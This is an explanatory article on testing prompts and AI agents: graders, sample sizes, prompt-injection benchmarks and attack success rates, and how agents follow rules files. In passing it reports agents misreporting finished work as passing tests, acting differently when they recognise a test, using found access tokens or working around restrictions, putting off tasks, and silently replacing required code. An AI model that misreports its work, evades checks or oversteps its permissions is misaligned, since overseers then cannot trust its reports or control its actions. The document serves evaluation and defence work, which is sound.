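A prompt test needs an input, a property that the output or action must have, a grader that checks for the property, and enough runs to allow for the model's randomness. A test of the recruiting assistant might look like this:

```
input:     CV 17, with a hidden instruction added
property:  average score within 3 points of the clean CV's;
           no call to the email tool
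grader:    code
runs:      50 with the instruction, 50 without
```

Nobody knows the right score for CV 17, so the first property requires only that the hidden instruction make almost no difference to the score. The second property concerns an action, so the grader has to check the harness's record of tool calls. The model's answer is poor evidence because the model could send an email and then write that it hadn't.

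Code is good at grading exact properties like these, but it can still make mistakes. *SecOPD* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, includes a manual audit of 46 maths problems that an undefended model had answered correctly but the trained model had apparently got wrong. In 12 of them, the trained model's answer was right, but the grader had failed to extract it or had rejected its format.

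A property can also be too narrow. *Render Before Reading* (2026) counts successful attacks in two ways. The strict count includes only attacks in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal with all the required details, while the relaxed count adds attempts with wrong or missing details. An agent that tried to pay an attacker but got the account number wrong would pass the strict test, but only because of a mistake that a bank couldn't rely on for protection.

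Some properties need judgement, such as whether the assistant's explanation of a score is fair to the candidate. A recruiter can assess this but can't read thousands of explanations after every edit, so developers often use a second model as the grader. In a security test, the grader may have to read text written by an attacker, and an injection that took over the agent might take over the grader too. For this reason, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents under attack, uses code instead of a grading model.

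### How PromptPex writes tests

Developers who write their own test inputs tend to cover the cases they have already thought of. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates test inputs from the prompt. Its running example is a prompt that takes a sentence and one of its words, and should return a tag for the word's part of speech, such as NN for a noun, or "Unknown" if no tag fits.

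PromptPex first has a model describe what counts as valid input. For this prompt, the model described it as a sentence and a single word from that sentence. The prompt doesn't specify whether a compound such as "ice cream" is allowed, so the description exposes a gap that the developer may want to fill.

The model then lists rules that the output must follow for any input. One rule is that the output must contain only the tag. PromptPex also generates the opposite of each rule, such as a rule that the output must include the tag and its full name, and writes tests for both. The opposites help produce inputs that could cause a model to break the real rule. One such test uses the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb, so a model might return two tags.

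Finally, PromptPex runs the tests on the models the developer is considering, and another model judges each output. The judge receives the prompt and the output but not the input, so it can only check whether the output complies with the prompt's rules. If a model tags a noun as a verb, the output passes. To check for correct answers, the developer has to supply them.

Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 publicly available prompts and four models, ranging from OpenAI's gpt-oss to a version of Llama with one billion parameters. For comparison, they asked GPT-5, which also wrote PromptPex's tests, to write good tests directly from each prompt. They considered a test more effective if it made a model break the prompt's rules. PromptPex's tests caused more violations on all four models, and its tests from reversed rules caused more than its tests from the original rules. The advantage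 was clearest on gpt-oss, the strongest of the four, where the directly written tests provoked few violations.

This way of scoring depends heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly failed unusual outputs, a tool that produced odd inputs would look better than it was. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such judges aren't fully reliable, and their judge came from the same family of models as the model that wrote the tests. They also ran each test only once per model, at a temperature that lets outputs vary a lot. The results are good evidence that PromptPex finds weak spots, but they don't show how often a given prompt fails.

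They also tried to do without a judge by turning the extracted rules into ordinary code and feeding it up to 100 random inputs per prompt. This failed for open-ended tasks, such as rewriting a paragraph more clearly, because there is no single right answer for the code to check. The code could check only superficial things, such as whether the names in the paragraph were still there.

For the recruiting assistant, PromptPex could test the scoring prompt but not the whole agent, since it handles only prompts with one text input and no earlier conversation. It also aims to generate valid inputs and isn't designed to produce attacks. The list of rules may be the most useful part, because it gives reviewers something like the separate requirements that prompts usually lack and shows how a model interpreted the wording. On average, about 89% of the rules were in the prompts, and many of the others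 filled gaps. However, a model that works only from the prompt can't be expected to notice that the developer left out a security rule.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose a developer runs a test 300 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, called the rule of three:

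```
no failures in n independent runs
→ failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence
```

The shortcut works because solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives a value very close to 3/n when n is large. The limit falls to 0.1% with 3,000 clean runs, but is about 14% with 20. A single clean run is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%.

Even 300 clean runs may not be enough. A prompt that passes them all could still fail just under 1% of the time, which would mean almost 1,000 failures for an employer with 100,000 applications.

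The runs also have to be independent, and repeating one test many times doesn't ensure this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, this suggests a success rate below 0.3% if all the attempts were independent, but only below about 2.7% if the ten attempts at each scenario effectively count as one.

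With the safeguards off, 29 attempts succeeded, all in ten scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 29 successes would have been spread over about 26 scenarios. Repeated attempts on one scenario evidently tend to produce the same result. It is therefore safer to count each scenario once, which gives a limit of 3/110, or about 2.7% of scenarios. For the same reason, a developer learns more from scoring 300 different CVs than from scoring one CV 300 times.

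### Inputs that nobody tested

The rule of three applies only to inputs like those in the test. If all 300 CVs came from software engineers writing in English, the result provides very little evidence about CVs from nurses or CVs in Polish. A random sample of last year's applications would make a better test, though this year's applicants may write differently.

Attackers look for inputs that make the prompt fail and reuse them, so a low failure rate on ordinary CVs doesn't indicate how often attacks will succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that most of the published defences it examined had passed fixed tests but failed against attackers who adapted to those defences.

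A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. The audit used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge rated whether awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice. The judge found this influence in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

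The audit examined the model's general behavior, so the share for a routine CV test might be much lower. Still, developers have a good reason to build test inputs from real applications, with personal details replaced, rather than write obviously artificial ones.

### When the model changes but the prompt doesn't

Regression tests for a prompt also have to cover model changes. In the part-of-speech example, gpt-oss usually returned only the tag, while GPT-3.5 often put "Output:" in front of it. The extra word would break a program that expected only a tag.

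Model developers now publish guides to such changes. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, says the model writes more concisely by default and suggests revisiting instructions to be concise, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. If the recruiting assistant's prompt asks for brief explanations because an older model rambled, the new model's explanations might be too short for a recruiter to check. In September, Anthropic advised developers to retest the setting for how much effort the model makes and to reconsider lines that tell it to think carefully, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also covers changes in how the model handles unattended tasks and text that users paste into their messages.

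A new model can improve security in one respect and weaken it in another. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. If a developer switched to it from Opus 5, the assistant might follow its scoring rules more reliably but be more easily persuaded by a message supposedly from the head of HR.

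A test's settings can change without the tester noticing. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, meant to run some newer Claude models without thinking (written reasoning before the answer), but later discovered that thinking had been on. Anthropic had changed the default, so leaving the setting blank no longer turned thinking off. Anthropic corrected the results in the September system card.

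The model named in a request may not be the one that answers. When one of Anthropic's filters blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead. This happened in 23% of runs in one of Gray Swan's tests and in about half of the coding runs. A regression test should therefore record the settings and, if the provider reveals it, the model that produced each answer.

Small test suites detect only large changes. If the assistant failed 3 of 300 tests with the old model and 6 of 300 with the new one, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, a developer would need about 2,300 independent runs on each model. Rules that the harness enforces are much easier to retest. For example, a few tests of ordinary code can confirm that the harness has no email tool, and a new model won't change the result.

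### Measuring tasks and attacks together

An agent could pass every security test by refusing to do anything, so AgentDojo, the benchmark behind the published results for CaMeL, measures useful work and successful attacks together. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 security cases.

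After each run, ordinary code inspects the agent's answer and the simulated accounts. AgentDojo reports three rates:

- the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it;
- the share of security cases in which it still completes the user's task correctly;
- the share in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

An agent can complete the user's task and also achieve the attacker's goal, as *SecOPD* notes, so the last two rates needn't add up to 100%.

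In the 2024 scores, which are now out of date, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign of incompetence. It can also mean that the agent didn't act at all. *Render Before Reading* recorded no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default prompt, but the agent had often put off payments when the request left out details. For the main experiments, the system prompt instead told the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

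Task scores under attack are also flawed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that some of the attack text planted in AgentDojo replaces information the agent needs for its task. In the bill-paying task, for example, the attack overwrites the bill, so an agent that ignores the attack still can't pay. The benchmark records a failure that no defence could have prevented.

The benchmark has also grown to 949 cases in version 1.2.1, because the office workspace now has 560 instead of 240. Two papers that report an "AgentDojo score" may therefore have run different tests.

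*AutoDojo* (2026), a successor, generates new attacks instead of relying on a fixed set. Its results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro show that a fixed set can make a defence look stronger than it is. With no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. Adding PIGuard, one of the detectors that Liu compared, cut that to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by more than a third, from 89.5% to 54.4%. The generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time with PIGuard on, more often than the fixed attacks did with no defence.

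*AutoDojo* also found that vague requests are riskier. In the banking tasks, undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 66.7% of cases when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and in 13.9% when the user specified everything. Tests for the recruiting assistant should include requests such as "deal with these applications", which a busy recruiter may well write.

### Injection rates in late 2026

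An injection success rate means little without the number of attempts. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was lower, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so a developer can't reliably calculate the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one.

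The setting matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark can be used to compare models from different developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, and Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on many models. According to Anthropic, the chance of at least one successful attack against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Claude models had their standard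 filters on, though none specific to prompt injection, and the other models may have had extra safeguards.

These attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic's system card also includes tests with an automated attacker called Shade, which Gray Swan trained on the scenarios used in the coding and computer-use tests. The browser attacks came from testing an older Claude model. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

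| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | With injection safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios, so the difference comes from the attacker. The stronger attacker also changed the ranking of the models. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the original Shade, but the stronger attacker raised the share of successful attempts from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5 and from 0.3% to 19.47% for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who had chosen a model based on the first results would have misjudged all three.

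Anthropic regards the stronger test as a stress test, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. This reasoning is fair for a company's private assistant but weaker for a popular coding agent. Attackers can install the agent and practise on it, though they still have to guess what the victim's project looks like.

All of the stronger Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that the older Opus 4.8 had answered, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The rule of three, which would put Fable 5.1's own failure rate below about 0.1%, doesn't really apply here. The filters determined which requests reached Fable 5.1, so those requests weren't a random sample of the attacks, and they came from only 40 scenarios. The combined figure of 56.87%, or 12.80% with safeguards, is the relevant one for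 someone using the product.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after Fable 5.1's, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. Comparing it with OpenAI's and Google's models is harder outside Gray Swan's benchmark. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that they used different injection tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported an internal test of connectors, which link the model to outside services.

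A single model's results can also change when the test changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In the later set of 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded in seven without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 with 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two reports. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reported, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean Opus 5 had become easier to attack.

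## How reliably do agents follow written instructions?

Even if nobody attacks the recruiting assistant, the company relies on it to follow the rules in its system prompt, such as never opening an applicant's file unless a recruiter asks. Studies from 2026 suggest that agents follow most written rules most of the time. That may be enough for rules about house style, but it is a weak basis for security. Agents have also caused some of the most damaging failures by following a rule too faithfully.

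### Rules that go against a model's habits

An agent that complies with a rule may only be doing what it would have done anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish following a rule from default behavior. They gave 12 models 60 coding jobs, each with 25 to 35 rules spread across the system prompt, tool and skill descriptions, project files and the user's messages. They also ran tasks with a rule withheld to see what the models did by default. Where they lacked that evidence, they mostly relied on earlier labels.

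Of the 12 models tested, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, followed 85.9% of the rules that applied, and the worst followed 72.1%. All 12 did worse on rules that went against default behaviour, with scores from 66.1% to 78.6%. These lower figures matter more for security, because a developer has little need for a rule against something the model never does. Models broke bans and upper limits 20.8% of the time, only slightly less often than they fell short of requirements and minimums (23.8%).

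These rates are for single rules, and a typical run had about 17 rules with a clear verdict. If a model followed each one 85.9% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would follow all 17 in about 8% of runs. Failures probably cluster in the harder jobs, so the real share is likely higher. Still, a developer with many essential rules shouldn't expect an agent to follow all of them.

The percentages are uncertain. A language model helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts, and in an earlier check it agreed with human reviewers only 69% of the time. The tested models are also several releases old, so current ones may well score higher. The gap between rules in general and rules that go against habit is better established. Among the verdicts that ordinary code could reach alone, the gap averaged 13.1 percentage points instead of 5.8.

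### More rules, longer inputs and different wording

Paixão and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models became less reliable as the number of instructions or the length of the input grew. Huang and colleagues didn't vary the number of rules, so their results don't show how far newer models have overcome this loss of reliability. It matters for security because agents have to follow safety rules alongside many other instructions. In the five coding agents that Paixão and colleagues studied, permissions and risky operations typically took up 2 to 6% of the instruction text.

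Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, looked for signs that a 278-word rules file loses its effect as work goes on. Agents with the file did three tasks in a row on the same project. Automated checkers raised more warnings per line of new code at the third task than at the first, but the difference could have been due to chance. Dhuri read the 31 warnings about the finished projects and found that all were false alarms.

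Where a developer puts a rule also matters, at least when two rules conflict. Huang and colleagues tested nine older models on four pairs of conflicting rules, planted in different places. Overall, rules in the system prompt, the project's files and the user's message tied for first, ahead of rules in tool descriptions. Rules in skill descriptions came last. Only six of the nine models showed exactly this order. If a safety limit appears only in a tool's description, an agent may therefore follow a careless line in AGENTS.md instead.

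A single sentence can have a much larger effect. Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects for *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. In each, the rules file specified one convention and the existing code used another, as if the team had changed its practice and forgotten to update the file. In one project, the file required Python's `print` command for reporting progress, but every module used a logging system. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project.

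The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu repeated the runs after adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report the conflict. With that sentence added, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and all the tests passed.

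Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, which ranks a rules file above code because the file is delivered as an instruction and the code as a tool result. The training that helps a model disregard instructions hidden in a web page may therefore also make it keep following a project's outdated rules.

Xu and Wu's sentence could backfire on a team whose file is right and whose code is wrong. If a team has just added a rule to use parameterised queries but hasn't yet converted its old code, an agent following the sentence would copy the unsafe code. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date.

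### Instructions that contradict each other

Conflicts also occur within a single system prompt. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, analysed the prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI as they stood in February 2026. For Claude Code, Mason divided the 1,490-line prompt into 56 blocks, compared them and labelled 21 conflicts by hand:

- four direct contradictions, in which a general section said to always use the to-do list tool, while the steps for saving code changes and opening pull requests said never to use it;
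- thirteen rules that appeared in two or three places with slightly different wording, which could drift apart if someone edited only one copy;
- two cases in which it was unclear which rule took priority;
- two cases in which one rule depended on another without saying so.

Mason estimates that ordinary code could have found 20 of the 21, though it would first need someone to label what each block covers.

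Mason also had a series of models read each of the three prompts and note anything interesting, with each model building on the earlier models' notes. The models reported 116 findings for Claude Code, 15 for Codex and 21 for Gemini CLI. These counts are a poor basis for ranking the products, because ten models read Claude Code's prompt, two read Codex's and three read Gemini CLI's. In corrections published in October, Mason acknowledged that nobody had recorded a human verdict on any of the 152 findings, so their accuracy is unknown.

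A reader can check some of the findings fairly easily. Gemini CLI's prompt required the model to explain every tool call in a sentence and to keep its output under three lines, which is impossible in a job with many calls. Another finding was that the fixed format Gemini CLI used to summarize long conversations had no place for preferences the user had asked the agent to remember. If this finding is right, a user who had saved a preference such as "ask before deleting files" could lose it partway through a job.

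All three prompts told the agent to keep going until the task was finished and also to ask before acting when a task was ambiguous. An agent that runs into a restriction has to choose between these instructions. Mason studied only the text of the prompts, so the analysis can't show how often such conflicts lead to a bad decision.

Dhuri measured the harm caused by an accidental conflict between two lines of a rules file. Four coding agents worked on small web applications, and Dhuri graded the results with hidden tests. One line told the agents to implement exactly what each task asked. The other told them to make any operation that might be retried, such as a payment, require a unique key from the caller, so that a retry wouldn't take effect twice. Most of the relevant tasks didn't mention keys.

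Codex added the key requirement anyway, so its programs rejected ordinary requests. It passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a rules file, but only 67.7% with one. The difference was under 2.5 percentage points for each of the other agents. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, even though its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests it had added did pass, probably because they were based on the same reading of the rule.

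Codex's reading was defensible because a third line told agents to choose the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous. Four agents read the same 278 words, and one reached a different conclusion from the other three. A team that tests its rules file with one agent can't assume that another will interpret it the same way.

### Do rules files help coding agents?

Most teams write a rules file to get better code, and security rules are usually a small part of it. The evidence that rules files improve code is mixed.

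Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median running time was 28.6% lower and median output length was 16.6% lower. They didn't measure whether the code was correct, but they inspected 50 of the tasks to make sure the agent hadn't given up.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested correctness on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less popular ones whose developers had written their own rules files. Three coding agents attempted the tasks, one of them with two models. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files generated by a model lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The generated files increased costs by 20 to 23%, and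 the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than once per hundred tasks when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. Following the rules evidently doesn't guarantee success, so a team can't conclude that its rules help just because its agent follows them.

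Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study had only 17 tasks, so even a 30-point effect would have gone undetected almost half the time. In the near misses, Khatri found that the agents lacked skill, not information about the project. One agent, for example, built the requested optimisation but introduced a bug that no context file would have prevented.

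Khatri offers an explanation for the disagreement between the earlier studies, but it can't fully explain their different findings on cost. A file can change the outcome only on a task that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and these borderline tasks differ between agents. Six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were borderline for only one of them. This could explain differences in success rates, but the studies disagree about cost, and Lulla and colleagues didn't measure success. Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too and still found higher costs, so a difference between agents can't be the full explanation.

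The content of the files may matter more. In one of Khatri's projects, a file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and took about a quarter less time. This was an exploratory result from five tasks, but it makes sense that a file would save time when it contains something the agent could otherwise learn only from a 20-minute test run.

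### Does security guidance make generated code safer?

In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (August 2026) tested how asking for secure code in a prompt affects the code a model writes. They gave 424 Python tasks that invite unsafe solutions, such as running system commands, to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model attempted every task under five system prompts. The first asked only for correct code, the second added style and format rules, and the other three added security guidance in different forms. Two scanners then searched the code for known weaknesses.

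With the bare prompt, GPT-4o produced no usable code for 338 of the tasks, so the table compares the second prompt with the last. The last prompt told the model to write secure code and to assume that malicious users might reach it.

| | GPT-4o, style rules only | GPT-4o, with security guidance | Llama, style rules only | Llama, with security guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files with at least one warning | 76.3% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
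| Share of warnings rated high severity | 20.8% | 13.6% | 21.2% | 24.4% |
| Sampled tasks in which the model replaced a construct that the task required | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

For GPT-4o, the guidance mostly changed the kind of weakness. The share of warnings rated low severity rose from 32.0% to 43.5%, which is still some improvement. Warnings about code that runs text as a program became rarer, while warnings about unsafe system commands made up a larger share.

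Llama's ten-point drop may not mean that it wrote safer code, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the paper's title. With the security guidance, Llama produced no usable code for 150 tasks, up from 51 without it. If it mainly skipped the riskiest tasks, the remaining files would look safer even if its coding hadn't improved.

The last row of the table shows that GPT-4o often substituted a safer function without saying so when a task called for an unsafe one. Many developers would welcome the change, but it could cause trouble in a program that depends on the original function, and the developer would want to know about it.

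These figures probably don't describe current models. Dhuri's rules file included several security rules, such as using parameterised queries and never writing passwords into code. Dhuri found no real bugs of the kinds the checkers looked for in any agent's finished work, with or without the file, so the rules had nothing to improve. But the tasks were ordinary and didn't invite unsafe code. The 31 false alarms are also a reason to treat Urmi and colleagues' percentages as measures of warnings rather than confirmed weaknesses.

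### Enforcing essential rules outside the model

One response is to use written instructions to guide the agent's behaviour and ordinary code to enforce anything essential. The main coding agents already do some of this, though Barbaste and colleagues note that Codex relies more on the operating system to guarantee safety, while Claude Code relies more on layers of review.

Dhuri's study offers some direct evidence for this approach. In three sets of tests, agents met a boundary. For example, an approved service refused their request, while an older one marked "do not use" would have accepted it. A gate written in ordinary code guarded the forbidden route. Agents tried to cross in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and in 2 of 45 with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In another 45 runs, with no gate and a file that contained no relevant rules, forbidden requests reached the service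 in seven.

Five attempts are too few to show whether the rules file made any difference. Because of an error in the script, Dhuri also never ran the rules file without the gate at these boundaries. One agent's results suggest that the file had some influence. In one test without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs. With the file, it tried to do so in only one of five runs, and the gate stopped it.

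The rules that developers actually write are harder to enforce. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, used a model to pick out the security rules and compared them with the controls built into Claude Code. Only about 4 to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a permission setting can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking that command, which releases a software package to the public. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no matching control, because the built-in controls can recognise commands and file paths but can't search a commit for secrets.

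Yan counted only controls that need no extra code and cover the whole rule, so the low percentage shows that enforcement can take a lot of work, not that it is impossible. For example, a team could write a scanner for secrets or give the agent no access to them. Yan also points out that a developer who writes a security rule in CLAUDE.md gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it.

Written instructions still matter when there are also controls in code. Yan cites a review in which removing one sentence about a task's permitted scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. The same review rated the lists of forbidden commands that come with agents 69.0 to 98.6% "fragile", so a check written in code isn't necessarily strong.

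### Explaining the reason for a rule

The other response is that code-like rules are the wrong ideal for a language model. If a model is told what a rule is for, it can work out what to do in a case that nobody foresaw, whereas a conventional program needs exact rules because it can't consider their purpose.

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which guides the model's training, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic argues that fixed rules can't anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model applies them where they don't serve their purpose. It kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, where predictable behaviour is worth the loss of flexibility.

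The same argument can apply to a prompt. Suppose the recruiting assistant's instructions say never to quote a CV when explaining a score. An assistant with only that rule could still paraphrase a candidate's account of an illness. If the prompt added that the rule protects applicants' privacy, the assistant would have a reason to leave out the illness. But it might also quote a harmless-looking sentence because no privacy is at stake. That would be a mistake if the rule also existed to keep hidden instructions from reaching another system. An explanation helps with unforeseen cases only if it is complete, and it makes the prompt longer.

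Codex's key requirements and the outdated conventions in Xu and Wu's projects are failures that this argument predicts, because the agents applied a rule where it no longer served a purpose. They are weaker evidence that explanations would help, because three of Dhuri's four agents handled the same rule sensibly without being given a reason, and Xu and Wu solved their problem with another unexplained rule about which source takes precedence. Neither study compared a rule alone with the same rule and its reason.

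Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described incidents in which Claude mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Without a comparable model trained on rules without explanations, these incidents can't show whether explanations made such behaviour more or less likely.

Developers can't enforce some rules with technical controls. The company can keep the assistant from emailing applicants by removing the email tool, and explaining the ban to the model would add little. But if a CV mentions the candidate's home town throughout, no technical control can stop the town from influencing the score. The company has to rely on its instructions to the model and test whether the scores change when the town does.
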